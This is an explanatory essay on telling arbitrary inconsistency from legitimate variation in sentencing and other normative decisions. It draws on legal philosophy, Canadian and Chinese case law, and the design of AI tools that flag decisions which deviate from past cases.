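# Consistency and Legitimate Variation When AI Systems Check Normative Decisions

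## What does it mean to call two decisions inconsistent?

Judges, content moderators and officials make normative decisions when they apply a standard about what people may do, or what they deserve, to a particular case. Two of them can apply the same standard to similar cases and reach different results. Courts and governments have long used appeals, guidelines and supervisors to limit these differences. Some now also use software, often based on artificial intelligence (AI), that compares each decision with earlier ones and flags any that stand out. These flags are useful only if the software's designers had a sound idea of what an inconsistency is.

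In an invented example, a man in Harwick and a man in Dunmore each steal a coat worth £150 from a shop and plead guilty. Each has two previous convictions. The man in Harwick goes to prison for three months and the man in Dunmore for six. A clerk enters both cases in a table with columns for the offence, the value, the plea, the number of previous convictions and the sentence, and only the sentences differ.

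### Four explanations for one gap

The table may leave out something relevant. Suppose the Harwick man's convictions were for driving offences and the Dunmore man's were for shoplifting, both within the past year. The Dunmore judge then had a good reason for the longer sentence, but the table shows only that each man had two convictions. This is an *unrecorded difference*, a relevant difference between two cases that is missing from the data used to compare them. In *A Review of Consistency in Sentencing*, Poppleton, Wedlock and colleagues (2021) surveyed the research for the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges in England and Wales. They point out that the Council's own survey of Crown Court sentences covered the number of an offender's previous convictions but not their nature. They also cite one study that counted 229 factors in sentencing and another that put the figure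 at 292, so no table will include them all.

Chinese theft law shows how one fact missing from a record can hide a relevant difference between two cases. Xinhua's *China raises threshold for recognizing theft* (2013) reports that a national interpretation set 1,000 yuan as the sum at which a theft can count as criminal, and allowed courts to halve it when the thief has a record of theft or the victim is a medical patient. The Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026) still cites the interpretation in guiding cases for prosecutors. Under this rule, a theft of 600 yuan can meet the threshold if the victim is a patient but not if the victim is a healthy neighbour, yet the two thefts would look identical in a record that listed only amounts.

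The two towns may also have different rules. Suppose national law lets each province set its own starting point for shop theft, and Dunmore's province has chosen six months. A *local rule* is a standard that a province, court district or community has authority to set for itself. China is again a real example, since its provinces set their own theft thresholds to suit their economies. Hao and Ma (2015), in *A Discussion on the Issue of Amount Accumulation of Two Theft*, report thresholds at the time of 1,000 yuan in Henan and 2,000 in Jilin, so a theft of 1,500 yuan met the threshold only in Henan. Hao and Ma complain that such regional differences make justice more arbitrary. They may be right, but they are criticizing the rule, and a Jilin judge who applied Jilin's threshold did nothing wrong.

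The judges may also have seen the same facts and worked under the same rules, but given the facts different weight. Suppose each man is the only parent of a small child, and both towns have had a run of shop thefts. The law requires judges to consider the harm to dependants and the need to deter other thieves, but doesn't rank them. The Harwick judge gave more weight to the child, and the Dunmore judge to deterrence. This is a *permitted weighing*, a choice between competing considerations that the law leaves to the person deciding. Schwartz (2026), a sitting judge, writes in *The art of judging in the era of AI* that in such cases the weighing is itself the judging, and that no calculation could have fixed the right weights beforehand.

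Finally, the Dunmore judge may have reached the case at the end of a long day and picked six months out of irritation. That would be an *arbitrary difference*, one that no relevant fact, local rule or permitted weighing explains. Poppleton and colleagues list the time of day, the caseload and the organisation of the court among the factors that should not affect a sentence but might.

Only the arbitrary difference is a fault, and the rest are *legitimate variation*. Two decisions are *inconsistent*, in the strict sense, when their outcomes differ although the cases are alike in every respect that is relevant under the governing standard. The man with the recent shoplifting convictions was therefore never a like case, although he looked like one in the table. There is also no inconsistency where a local rule explains the difference, because the two courts were applying different standards.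 Where a permitted weighing explains it, the decisions really are inconsistent, but the law allows it.

How far the law should tolerate such differences is open to argument. Harris (2019), in *Consistency in sentencing*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, accepts that most offences have a range of sentences that are "not wrong", and that two judges may choose different sentences within it. But he makes an exception for co-defendants. If two people commit a robbery together, every relevant factor is the same for both, and one gets four years while the other gets three, Harris thinks the first has a fair grievance even though both sentences are within the range. If three years was too low to be lawful, the grievance disappears, because a court should not correct one mistake by making another.

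### Why the two numbers settle nothing

A reader who knows only that one sentence was three months and the other six cannot tell which explanation is right, and could easily guess wrong. Harris rejects definitions of disparity that only compare sentences, because they don't show whether either sentence was proper. Poppleton and colleagues describe a study in which courts in areas with a high proportion of Muslim residents seemed to sentence more severely. The pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted more fully for the characteristics of the cases. One study does not clear the courts of bias in general, but anyone who relied only on the raw comparison would have accused those judges of a bias that the fuller data did not support.

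The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Because no dataset is complete, a defender of the Dunmore judge can always say that something relevant must be missing from the table, even when nothing is.

Decisions can match and still be bad. Harris imagines a law that sets a minimum of three years for burglary. Two burglars each get three years, although one of them deserves only two. A tool that looks for differences between sentences would find none, even though one burglar is serving a year too long. Anthony Bottoms, a criminologist whom Poppleton and colleagues quote, makes the same point with a family story about a woman who, in her eighties, still told people that her father had made her wear a bib at meals when she was five. He believed in equal treatment, and her younger sisters still spilled their food.

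Reasons matter most for telling whether two decisions differ because of a permitted weighing of considerations or for no good reason. A judge who weighs considerations is using *discretion*, the authority to choose among outcomes that the governing rules permit. Legal Action Group's *Issues of judgment*, a text on tribunals, defines the word in its narrow sense as the decision-maker having a choice. But people can also choose on a whim. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took up this problem in *Discretion*, an essay written in 1956 and published in 2013, where he asked which values discretion threatens and which it maintains. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* explains that Hart saw discretion as a reasoned and constrained way of deciding, between applying a fixed rule and choosing arbitrarily.

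On Hart's account, the Dunmore judge exercised discretion if he weighed deterrence against the child's needs, but not if he was merely irritable. The facts of the case and the six-month sentence are the same in both versions, which differ only in how the judge reached his decision. Written reasons help show how a judge decided, but Poppleton and colleagues warn that a judge may mention a factor that had no effect on the sentence or leave out one that did.

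### Same result or same method

Consistency can mean that like cases end in similar results, which is *consistency of outcome*, or that every decision-maker follows the same steps, which is *consistency of method*. The Sentencing Council promotes consistency of method, which it calls consistency of approach. Under most of its guidelines, a judge first assesses the offender's culpability and the harm done, using a closed list of factors. The judge then takes a starting point from a table and adjusts it up or down for aggravating and mitigating factors, using an open list. A guideline contains around 50 factors. Judges who follow it will still give different sentences in cases that look much the same, and Poppleton and colleagues regard this as proper. They cite a suggestion that guidelines could increase the spread of sentences by prompting judges to consider things they used to ignore.

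Harris thinks consistency of method means little on its own. A system that put brown-haired offenders through one procedure and everyone else through another would apply its method with perfect consistency. More realistically, two judges can follow the same guideline, place the same offender in different categories, and both count as consistent in the Council's sense. Harris therefore considers both method and result. He thinks judges should apply the same principles and reach results within the range those principles allow.

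This version is probably the most useful for judging software, because it shows that a comparison with past cases leaves out the permitted range. Past sentences give only an average, and somebody has to work out the range from the law. If most judges have been too harsh for years, a lawful sentence will stand out.

### One courthouse or two towns

It also matters where the two decisions come from. If both men had appeared before different judges in the same Harwick courthouse, a local rule could not explain the gap, because it would bind both judges. The possible explanations would then be unrecorded differences, permitted weighing and arbitrariness. Poppleton and colleagues report on researchers who used computers to extract 52 factors from more than 7,000 transcripts of judges' sentencing remarks in England and Wales. Most of the disparities they found were between judges rather than between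 courts.

Variation between places is harder to interpret, because any of the four explanations could apply and the mix of cases may also differ. After the riots of August 2011, the probability of prison for commercial burglary rose from 47 to 84 per cent at one Manchester court, while in Norwich it fell from 49 to 45 per cent. A senior Manchester judge had set a precedent for heavier sentences in riot cases, and the rise appeared only in courts that heard such cases. Someone who did not know about the riots would see only that two courts with similar rates had diverged. Whether the heavier sentences were right is a separate question, and the Sentencing Council had issued no guidance at the time on crimes committed during public disorder.

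Mallett, in *Judicial Discretion in Sentencing*, calls the regional disparity between similar offenders in New Zealand unacceptable. That judgment is sound if the offenders are alike and no region has authority to set its own standard. It would be wrong to judge differences between Chinese provinces' theft thresholds the same way, because national law gives provinces the power to set them.

### What the software compares

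A tool that checks decisions for consistency needs a *comparison group*, the set of past decisions against which it measures a new one. Many tools also issue a *deviation alert*, an automatic warning that a draft decision differs from the comparison group by more than a set amount. The same sentence can set off an alert with one comparison group and not with another. Suppose the average sentence for shop theft across the country is three and a half months, and the tool warns a judge whose draft is more than two months away from the average. The six-month sentence in Dunmore is two and a half months above the average, so it sets off an alert. If the group is restricted to thieves with recent convictions for theft, the average is five and a half months. The Dunmore sentence then no longer sets off an alert, but the three-month sentence in Harwick would if it were measured against that group.

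Whoever defines a "similar" case has a lot of influence over which decisions count as inconsistent. In China, where courts already use such alerts, court authorities often set this definition rather than the law, as Luo (2026) reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* reports in general terms that judges found the cases they were offered too dissimilar to be of much use.

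AI tools make or could make such comparisons in at least four settings. In Kazakhstan's courts, a system has compared judicial decisions and identified anomalies since December 2023, according to *Digital transformation of the judicial system* by Mergaliyev, who chairs the country's Supreme Court. Online platforms can check a moderator's ruling on a post against rulings on similar posts. Public agencies can do the same with officials' decisions on benefits, visas or permits. AI developers use one model to grade another's answers against a *value standard*, the set of principles or preferences that they train a model to follow in its judgments. However, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that a grading model may flag a violation when it checks an answer against one rule alone but none when it checks the same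 answer against 57 rules that include that one.

In each setting the question is whether a tool can reduce arbitrary differences without removing legitimate variation, and there is some reason to expect a trade-off. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (European Chinese Law Research Hub, 2026) describes fieldwork on criminal proceedings in China. The fieldwork suggests that one system made sentencing more consistent, but also that prosecutors who saw the recommended sentence first found it very hard to depart from it, even where the facts might have called for that. Schwartz expects even a tool that makes no mistakes to reduce legitimate variation, because a polished analysis can make one permissible outcome look like the only one. She calls this effect "discretion flattening". Her evidence comes from experiments on how people in general treat advice from machines, so her claim about judges is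 a reasonable prediction more than a finding.

Suppose the Dunmore judge cuts six months to three because of a deviation alert. The gap in the clerk's table closes whatever the reason for the original sentence. If he chose six months because he was tired and irritable, the change removes an arbitrary difference. If the man had already stolen twice that year, the judge has ignored a good reason for the longer sentence. If the province had set a six-month starting point, he has disregarded local law. If he had weighed deterrence against the child's interests and put deterrence first, he has given up a choice that was his to make.

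## Why should like cases be decided alike, and when may decision-makers differ?

A judge needs a reason to give up a lawful choice for the sake of consistency. Most lawyers assume such a reason exists. Philosophers of law have been less sure, and some think the maxim that like cases should be decided alike has no content of its own.

### What consistency is good for

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described a just distribution as one in which people's shares are in proportion to their merit. Equals therefore get equal shares, and quarrels begin when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. He wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but that democrats take merit to mean free birth, oligarchs wealth, and aristocrats excellence.

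In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart thought that treating like cases alike and different cases differently was a central part of justice. But any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so the maxim gives no guidance until someone decides which similarities and differences matter. When an official applies a law, the law usually settles that. Hart concluded that an official can administer even a bad law justly, in a limited sense, by applying it to everyone it covers without prejudice or caprice.

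This thin kind of justice matters partly because people care how they are treated compared with others. If a robber gets twelve years when another got ten in an identical case, nobody can point to anything he did to deserve the extra two. Consistency also limits the power of officials. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in 1949 that officials find it easiest to act arbitrarily when they can pick out a few people to bear a burden, because a burden on everyone provokes resistance. Finally, consistency makes decisions easier to predict, so people can plan around them. A firm that knows how courts read a tax rule can work out what a sale will cost.

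Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, examined these reasons and found them weaker than they look. For example, if a judge was free to ignore the earlier ten-year sentence, the robber who gets twelve may reasonably suspect prejudice. A duty to follow the earlier sentence would ease that suspicion and publicly affirm that the law treats the two men as equals. Marmor accepts both benefits but thinks that published reasons and appeals would often achieve them better, without removing the discretion we want judges to have. A prejudiced judge could also evade the duty by finding some difference between the cases. Marmor allows that where a particular prejudice is widespread, as with race, perhaps no precaution is too much.

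Marmor thinks the importance of predictability depends on the area of law. Taxpayers should be able to calculate what they will owe, but a would-be robber has no claim to know the exact sentence for robbery. Marmor sees no social goal that precise prediction would serve, so long as every sentence stays within a fair and proportionate range. He is thinking of people who have not yet committed a crime. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty has a better claim to know roughly what sentence to expect, as does a victim deciding whether to give evidence.

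### Is the principle empty?

Aristotle's difficulty about merit led Westen, an American law professor, to say that we should stop talking about equality altogether. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), he argues that nobody can say two people are alike in the relevant way without a standard that specifies which features are relevant and how to treat people who have them. But anyone who has that standard, he argues, already knows how to treat each person, so the idea of equality adds nothing.

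Suppose the rule is that a first-time thief who takes goods worth less than £200 pays a fine. Ann and Ben both fit the description, so both pay. Ben would owe the fine even if Ann didn't exist, so adding that the two should be treated equally doesn't change the result. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's conclusions that statements about equality reduce to simpler statements about rights, and that turning rights into equality creates confusion and unnecessary work. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, is nearly as critical of the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. He thinks it often keeps the people who use it from seeing that they need some criterion of likeness.

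This is a serious problem for anyone who checks decisions by comparing them, because they need a criterion for which cases are alike. If they take it from the law, the comparison is an indirect way of checking whether each decision followed the law. They could instead use whichever columns happen to be in the dataset, but they would still need a reason to think that similarity in those columns matters.

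Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* replies that Westen shows only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. Chemerinsky argues that we still need the idea because we have no other concept for recognizing that a difference in treatment matters. That seems right about the burden of explanation, since an official who treats two people differently owes them a reason. Westen could answer that the official already owed each of them a reason under the standard.

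Westen's argument has more trouble with standards that leave the outcome open. Marmor imagines that any sentence from eight to twelve years would be proportionate for a certain armed robbery, and that no reason favours one figure over another. The first robber gets ten years and the second gets twelve. On Westen's method, we ask only whether each man got what the standard allows, and each did. If the second man still has a complaint, it can only be that the first got less. Harris thinks co-defendants can have a fair grievance of this kind, so he is committed to saying that equality is not empty.

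Peters (1997) identifies the principle that such a complaint would need, which is that the way one person was treated is itself a reason to treat an identical person in the same way. This is a substantive claim that could be false. He agrees with Westen that the traditional version of the principle is a tautology, since it says that people entitled to equal treatment are entitled to equal treatment.

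Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, object that the like-cases maxim has too much content, not too little. They put the maxim into formal terms and derive from it both Aristotle's rule of proportion and the principle of integrity defended by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, so it cannot be vacuous. They worry that it settles far more cases than we would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

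### Repeating a decision and repeating a mistake

In *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Strauss (2002) poses the maxim as a question. Marmor answers it by first setting aside most cases. When good reasons fully determine one decision, the same reasons will determine the next, so no separate principle of likeness is needed. The principle matters only when reasons do not fully settle the decision.

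Marmor describes three ways in which that can happen. A judge may have to pick a number from a range, as with the robbery. A court may have to choose between values with no common measure, such as economic efficiency and protecting the environment. Or a concept, such as dishonesty, may be vague. A teacher who slightly exaggerates a troubled pupil's achievements is not being dishonest, and a large enough exaggeration would be dishonest, but nobody can say exactly where dishonesty begins. In each situation, once one court has decided, the question is whether the next court should follow it just because the cases are alike.

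Marmor thinks that when two cases are alike, the second court has some reason to follow the first, but this reason is often weak, and there can be good reasons to decide differently. The effects of a ruling may take decades to appear, and courts that try different rulings can learn which works better, provided somebody monitors the results. Different populations may also reasonably prefer different balances between the same values. Marmor mentions that in most federal systems the courts of one region need not follow those of another. The argument about learning is more convincing for environmental law than for prison terms, where experimenting means giving some people longer sentences than others for similar crimes.

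All of this assumes that the first decision was lawful. Suppose the right sentence for a burglary is two to three years, and the first burglar got five by mistake. If one person's treatment is in itself a reason to treat the next person identically, there is some reason to give the second burglar five years too, which hardly anyone would accept. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that a judge's error does not oblige him to persist in it. Peters agrees in *Foolish Consistency*, an earlier article on precedent, and rejects equality as a reason to follow past decisions.

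Errors of leniency are a little harder, because if the first burglar got only one year, the second will naturally want the same sentence. But Harris's answer, that a court should not correct one mistake by making another, seems right here too.

Courts sometimes have good reason to follow a decision they think was wrong. People may have bought houses or signed contracts in reliance on it, and the court may itself be mistaken in thinking the decision wrong. Both reasons depend on more than the likeness between cases, and their force varies by context. Reliance, for example, matters a great deal in property law but very little in sentencing. The possibility of error is a reason to re-examine the earlier court's reasoning, which a list of past outcomes does not contain.

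### Hart and Dworkin on discretion

Marmor assumes that the law can leave more than one outcome open. Dworkin denied that it does so in hard cases, where no settled rule clearly gives the answer. His argument depends on distinguishing several meanings of "discretion", which he did in *The Model of Rules* (1967) using the example of an army sergeant.

A lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to use judgment, because it may be unclear who the five are, but the order gives him a standard to meet. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense. In a second weak sense, an official has discretion when nobody can overrule his decision. If the lieutenant instead says to take any five men, the order sets no standard for the choice, and the sergeant has *strong discretion*. Others can still criticise him for choosing stupidly or spitefully, but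 any five men he picks will satisfy the order.

Judges have discretion in the weak senses, but Dworkin argued that they lack it in the strong sense, because legal principles bind them even when no rule settles a case. In his best-known example, a New York case of 1889, a young man murdered his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will. The statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, disputed both Dworkin's conclusion and the division between rules and principles on which it rests. Dworkin later imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman ability who works out the theory that best fits and justifies all of a community's law. For Dworkin, a hard case has a right answer even if lawyers go on disagreeing about it and nobody can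 prove who is correct.

Hart thought that existing law leaves some cases unsettled, because legislators cannot foresee every situation and have not decided what they want in the ones they did not foresee. His example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. Its makers wanted peace in the park and were thinking of cars and buses. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car, which Hart, as quoted by Shaw, calls "moderately dangerous to the old, but great fun for the young". The rule-makers never decided how much peace to give up for that kind of fun, so whoever decides the case has to make the rule's aim more definite.

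In *Discretion*, Hart uses a dinner party to explain what discretion is. A young hostess has some beautiful old silver knives, but they are heavy and blunt, and one guest is an elderly judge with shaky hands. She wants both a handsome table and comfortable guests, and no rule settles how much of one to give up for the other. She thinks through what might go wrong and consults a more experienced friend, who advises the second-best set. Hart said that we would more naturally call such a decision wise or sound than right or wrong. If someone challenges it, the hostess can explain how she reached it or point out that the party went well. The explanation can justify her choice even if the party is a disaster.

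Discretion in Hart's sense lies between acting on preference and following a clear rule. Someone who chooses a martini because they prefer it to sherry does not claim to have acted on any principle, and someone who stands for the national anthem is following a clear rule that settles what to do. The hostess exercises discretion, and so does a judge who makes a permitted weighing.

Hart also distinguished two kinds of legal discretion. It is *express* when lawmakers openly leave the choice to the judge, as in sentencing or decisions about "the best interests of the child". It is *tacit* when they tried to write a definite rule but the rule turns out not to settle the case. Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, highlights Hart's remark that fit with the rest of the legal system counts for a lot when judges are trying to apply a rule, but may count for very little in express discretion.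 Hart meant fit with other legal rules and doctrines, not with other judges' sentences. Still, someone who accepts his view cannot simply assume that arguments for consistency in interpreting statutes also apply to sentencing.

Dajović's reading also brings the two sides somewhat closer. On his account, a judge interpreting a disputed statute first looks to its purpose and its place in the wider law, much as Dworkin would want. The judge exercises discretion proper only when those arguments conflict and choosing between them requires moral, political or economic reasons. The two sides then disagree about whether the law could have supplied the answer at that last stage.

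Showing that judges are predictable does not settle when they may differ. *Algorithms and adjudication* (Lucy, 2023) describes a study in which a model predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 79 per cent. Lucy argues against the belief that algorithms could replace judges in hard cases, which he says requires law to be more certain and determinate than any normal account of it allows. A model can learn what judges tend to do even where the law does not require it, so a predictable decision is not necessarily the only correct one.

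### Checkerboard laws and self-governing places

Dworkin made his strongest argument for consistency in *Law's Empire* (1986). He asked readers to imagine a country divided over abortion whose legislature compromises by making abortion a crime for women born in even years but not for women born in odd years. He called this a *checkerboard* law. Almost everyone hates the idea, but it is hard to say why. The law looks fair because it gives each side some influence, and someone who thinks every abortion is a grave wrong should prefer it to a law that permits them all. Dworkin concluded that we must care about something besides fairness and justice. He called it *integrity*, the demand that a state act towards all its members on one coherent set of principles.

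A simpler explanation is that the law draws an arbitrary difference, because a woman's year of birth has nothing to do with abortion. Dworkin would answer that the split has a purpose, as a compromise between citizens who disagree, and that we need integrity to explain why this purpose does not excuse it. Marmor's *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* points out that Dworkin uses coherence both as part of an account of what makes a norm legally valid and as integrity, a value that governments ought to pursue.

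Integrity, in Dworkin's sense, may require a judge to abandon an old line of decisions that does not fit the principles behind the rest of the law. Matching past outcomes is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to pass his test.

Dworkin thought that integrity applies within a political community, not between communities. American states have their own authority over much of the law on compensation for injuries, so two states can adopt different principles without violating integrity. But the higher-level decision about which matters to leave to the states must be principled.

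The Chinese theft thresholds would probably pass, because they seem to apply one national principle that gives different numbers in richer and poorer provinces. But if two neighbouring court districts had no authority to make rules, and one regularly jailed shop thieves to deter others while the other regularly sent them for treatment, Dworkin could say that the state was treating its citizens according to two sets of principles.

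Raz (1992), in *The Relevance of Coherence*, suspected that coherence theories owed much of their popularity to John Rawls, and credited Dworkin with spreading interest in them among legal philosophers. Raz doubted that a legal system as a whole could be coherent, or would be better for it. Parliaments and courts build up the law over centuries, with different aims and many compromises, and a theory that presents the result as one moral vision ignores the politics that produced it. He was more willing to accept coherence within a single area of law, where conflicting rules can defeat their own purpose. On that view, it makes more sense to compare sentences for shop theft with one another than to look for one principle behind all of a country's criminal sentences.

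### Why two sound decisions can differ

Raz's doubts rest partly on *value pluralism*, the view that there are several genuine values which can conflict and have no single correct ranking. Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the most famous statement of this view, argues that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods, and that choosing more of one may unavoidably mean having less of another. Pluralism still rules out some decisions, such as a criminal sentence chosen out of spite, which serves none of these values.

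Marmor defines two options as *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are neither equal nor on a par. Raz had a test for telling incommensurable options from equal ones. Suppose a judge finds neither a year in prison (A) nor a long treatment order (B) better. Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A, in which the prisoner is held nearer to her family. If A and B were equal, A+ would have to be better than B, because it is better than A. If the judge still finds neither A+ nor B better, then A and B were not equal.

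The test shows how people rank options when they think carefully. It cannot rule out a ranking that nobody has found. Marmor adds that incommensurability does not mean indifference. Someone may be unable to rank two careers and still care deeply about which one she follows, and a community may likewise care which balance its courts strike.

Rawls gave a reason to tolerate differences that holds whether or not pluralism is true. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed what he called the *burdens of judgment*, the ordinary reasons why thoughtful people disagree in good faith. Evidence is complicated and conflicting, people who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently, concepts are vague, and people's different life experiences affect how they judge. The burdens give us a reason not to treat every disagreement as a sign of bias or laziness. They don't show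 that both sides are right, though, and since there may be one correct answer that fair-minded people keep missing, they don't give us a reason to stop looking for it.

Natural law theory, which derives law from basic requirements of reason, gives another reason decision-makers may differ. Thomas Aquinas distinguished two ways human law can come from more general principles. Some laws follow as conclusions, as the law against murder follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Others make a general idea specific, as a builder turns the general form of a house into a particular house. Aquinas called this *determinatio* and gave the example of punishment, where natural law requires that wrongdoers suffer some penalty but does not fix which one. John Finnis, who revived the idea in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), used the example of an architect commissioned to build a maternity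 hospital. The commission rules out many designs but leaves the exact height of the doors open.

These grounds support different kinds of variation. Determinatio best supports differences between local rules. Two countries can each choose a side of the road to drive on, but once a country has chosen, its drivers cannot choose again. Determinatio does little to justify differences between two judges in the same courthouse, unless the law leaves the last step of the choice to each judge. Value pluralism can support variation from case to case, because the conflict between values may arise anew in each one. The burdens of judgment support patience with variation wherever it occurs.

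### One burglary and two sentences

Suppose Nadia, who is 21 and addicted to opioids, breaks into a pharmacy at night and takes stock worth £900. She pleads guilty. The law allows any sentence from a two-year treatment order to eighteen months in prison, and requires judges to consider both deterrence and rehabilitation but does not rank them. Judge Oakes would send her to prison for a year, because burglars have broken into eleven pharmacies in the town since the spring. Judge Lind would make the treatment order, because Nadia has a place on a programme and a job offer, and would lose both if she went to prison.

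Part of this disagreement is about facts. Suppose the judges agreed that prison would deter other people from three burglaries but leave Nadia likely to commit four more, while the treatment order would deter nobody and leave her likely to commit two. The net result would be one more burglary with prison and two more with the order. If the number of burglaries were all that mattered, deterrence and rehabilitation could be measured in the same unit, and Judge Oakes would be right. In practice nobody has such figures, and two careful judges could estimate them differently.

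The judges' values conflict over considerations that the figures do not include. Judge Lind thinks that Nadia's recovery matters for her own sake as well as for the burglaries it would prevent. Judge Oakes agrees, but thinks that it does not justify one more frightened pharmacist. Learning more about Nadia or the town will not settle how they should weigh her recovery against the pharmacist's fear.

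Someone who believes that each case has a single right answer would say that at least one of these judges is mistaken. The right answer may lie in the rest of the law. If the legislature has put treatment first for young addicts in every related statute, Hercules might well side with Judge Lind. The mistaken judge need not be careless or biased, since the burdens of judgment affect everyone. But someone who holds this view will still see the gap between the sentences as evidence of error, and will want the judges to confer or a higher court to lay down a principle.

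Even someone who believes Nadia's case has a right answer has reason to be wary of letting a machine pick it, because the machine's engineers may not know what that answer is. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that a judge can know all the facts and still not know what she ought to do, a condition called *normative uncertainty*. A machine may look like Hercules, but its engineers usually have to fix its objective in advance, which can prevent it from taking their normative uncertainty into account.

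The pluralist would say that both sentences may be sound and that the difference between them is not evidence of a mistake. The judges must still give reasons, and Judge Oakes did not weigh the reasons if he never considered the treatment programme. The pluralist also has to answer a second offender, whose case was identical to Nadia's but who went to prison because it was listed before the other judge. The pluralist could truthfully tell this woman that the law permitted both sentences, but that would be little consolation. She could also decide that equality between the two women matters enough for the legislature to choose one approach and bind every judge to it, even though neither approach is better. The legal scholar Dan Markel appealed to equal treatment when he argued against discretionary sentencing. Hessick (2026) disagrees with him, so a commitment to treating offenders equally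 does not settle how much freedom judges should have.

The believer and the pluralist will both question Judge Oakes if he sentences both women himself, sending one to prison on Monday and giving the other a treatment order on Tuesday. The believer will say that he got one of the sentences wrong. The pluralist will accept that he may have changed his mind about deterrence, but she will want to know why.

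## How do legal systems separate legitimate variation from arbitrary difference?

Appeal courts have to deal with disagreements like the one between Judge Oakes and Judge Lind without first deciding whether every case has a single right answer. They use working tests to decide which differences to correct and which to leave alone. A decision that passes these tests may still be unsound. If a judge adds a month to a sentence out of irritation, the appeal court will probably never find out, and the sentence will usually be close enough to others to stand.

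### Canada: sentences that vary with the community

Canada has a single national criminal code, but its Supreme Court expects sentences to vary from place to place. The leading case is *R. v. C.A.M.* (1996), also cited as *R v M (C.A.)*. A father pleaded guilty to eleven counts, including incest and sexual assault, for abusing his nine children over several years. The trial judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The British Columbia Court of Appeal cut this to 18 years and eight months because it thought fixed terms should not normally total more than 20 years. The Supreme Court found no such ceiling in the law and restored the original sentence.

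It also said that appeal courts should intervene to reduce disparity only when a sentence is a "substantial and marked departure" from those that similar offenders customarily get for similar crimes. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer wrote that the search for one appropriate sentence will often be fruitless, because sentencing deals with individuals. He added that the right mix of sentencing goals depends on the needs and current conditions of the community where the crime took place, which a judge who sits there is likely to know. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal used almost the same words about needs and conditions in *R. v. Phinn (J.)* (2015).

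In *R v Lacasse* (2015), the local condition was how common drunk driving was. Tommy Lacasse had been drinking and had smoked cannabis when he crashed his car and killed two passengers. Jull's *The SCC Decision In Lacasse* reports that he was 20 at his sentencing hearing and had no criminal record, but had three speeding offences. Judge Couture sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. According to Sealy-Harrington and McGrade (2016), Couture justified the sentence's severity partly by the fact that nearly one in five cases in the Beauce, the region of Quebec where Lacasse lived, involved impaired driving. The Quebec Court of Appeal reduced the sentence to four years, but the Supreme Court of Canada restored the original sentence, with two judges dissenting.

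Justice Richard Wagner wrote for the majority that the frequency of a crime in a region is not in itself an aggravating factor. A judge may still consider it when balancing sentencing goals such as deterrence, provided the sentence is not clearly unfit. On this view, the judge could weigh the Beauce's greater need for deterrence without treating Lacasse's crime as worse for having happened there, though the distinction may matter little to Lacasse.

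York University's *Let's Talk About Lacasse, Part 1* (2016) notes that the decision also raised the already high bar for changing a sentence on appeal. A trial judge can therefore rely on local frequency with little risk that a higher court will examine the figures closely. Couture's figure needed closer examination because it was a share of cases, not a crime rate. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 100 criminal cases a year, 20 of them for drunk driving, and a city of 50,000 has 1,000 cases, 100 of them for drunk driving. Both places have two drunk driving cases per thousand residents, but these make up a fifth of the town's cases and only a tenth of the city's because the town has less other crime per resident.

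Sealy-Harrington and McGrade would object to the use of local crime rates in sentencing even if the figures were better. They point out that the judges in *Lacasse*, including the dissenters, agreed that courts may punish "good kids" more severely for living in "mad cities". York University's *Let's Talk About Lacasse, Part 2* (2016) also finds the use of local crime rates problematic. An offender is not responsible for what his neighbours do. Where crime is concentrated in poor districts, residents are more likely to be victims, and those who offend also serve longer sentences than they would elsewhere.

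A defender of the practice could reply that a deterrent sentence protects these same residents, and that they need the protection more than people in quieter places do. This is a fair point if longer sentences deter people and people in the area hear about them, but a count of past cases is not evidence of either.

Provincial appeal courts can also shape local practice by setting a starting point for an offence, much as the English guidelines do. Pender Litigation's *Starting Points and Sentencing Ranges* compares this method, which Alberta favours, with the more common use of ranges. In *R v Parranto* (2021), two men, Felix and Parranto, had pleaded guilty to trafficking wholesale quantities of fentanyl in unrelated operations. The trial judges sentenced Felix to seven years and Parranto to eleven. Alberta's appeal court set a starting point of nine years and raised the sentences to ten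 and fourteen years.

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the longer sentences by seven votes to two, and six of the nine judges accepted starting points as guidance. Justices Brown and Martin, quoted by infonews.ca, said that sentencing "must begin somewhere", but that the judge must still analyse the individual case. An appeal court cannot intervene just because a judge departed from the starting point. Justice Rowe agreed with the result but thought that starting points undermine judges' discretion, according to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2021).

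His worry is understandable. CTV News' *Supreme Court upholds 'starting-point' sentences for fentanyl dealers* called the nine years a "minimum sentence", though it also reported that starting points are not binding. A trial judge who made the same mistake would treat guidance as a local rule.

### How does a judge know what a place is like?

If criminal sentences may reflect local conditions, someone has to establish what those conditions are. The Department of Justice Canada's *The Changing Face of Conditional Sentencing* raises the question of how a judge can know "the temperament of the community". It cites an appeal judge's remark that trial judges are likely to be familiar with it.

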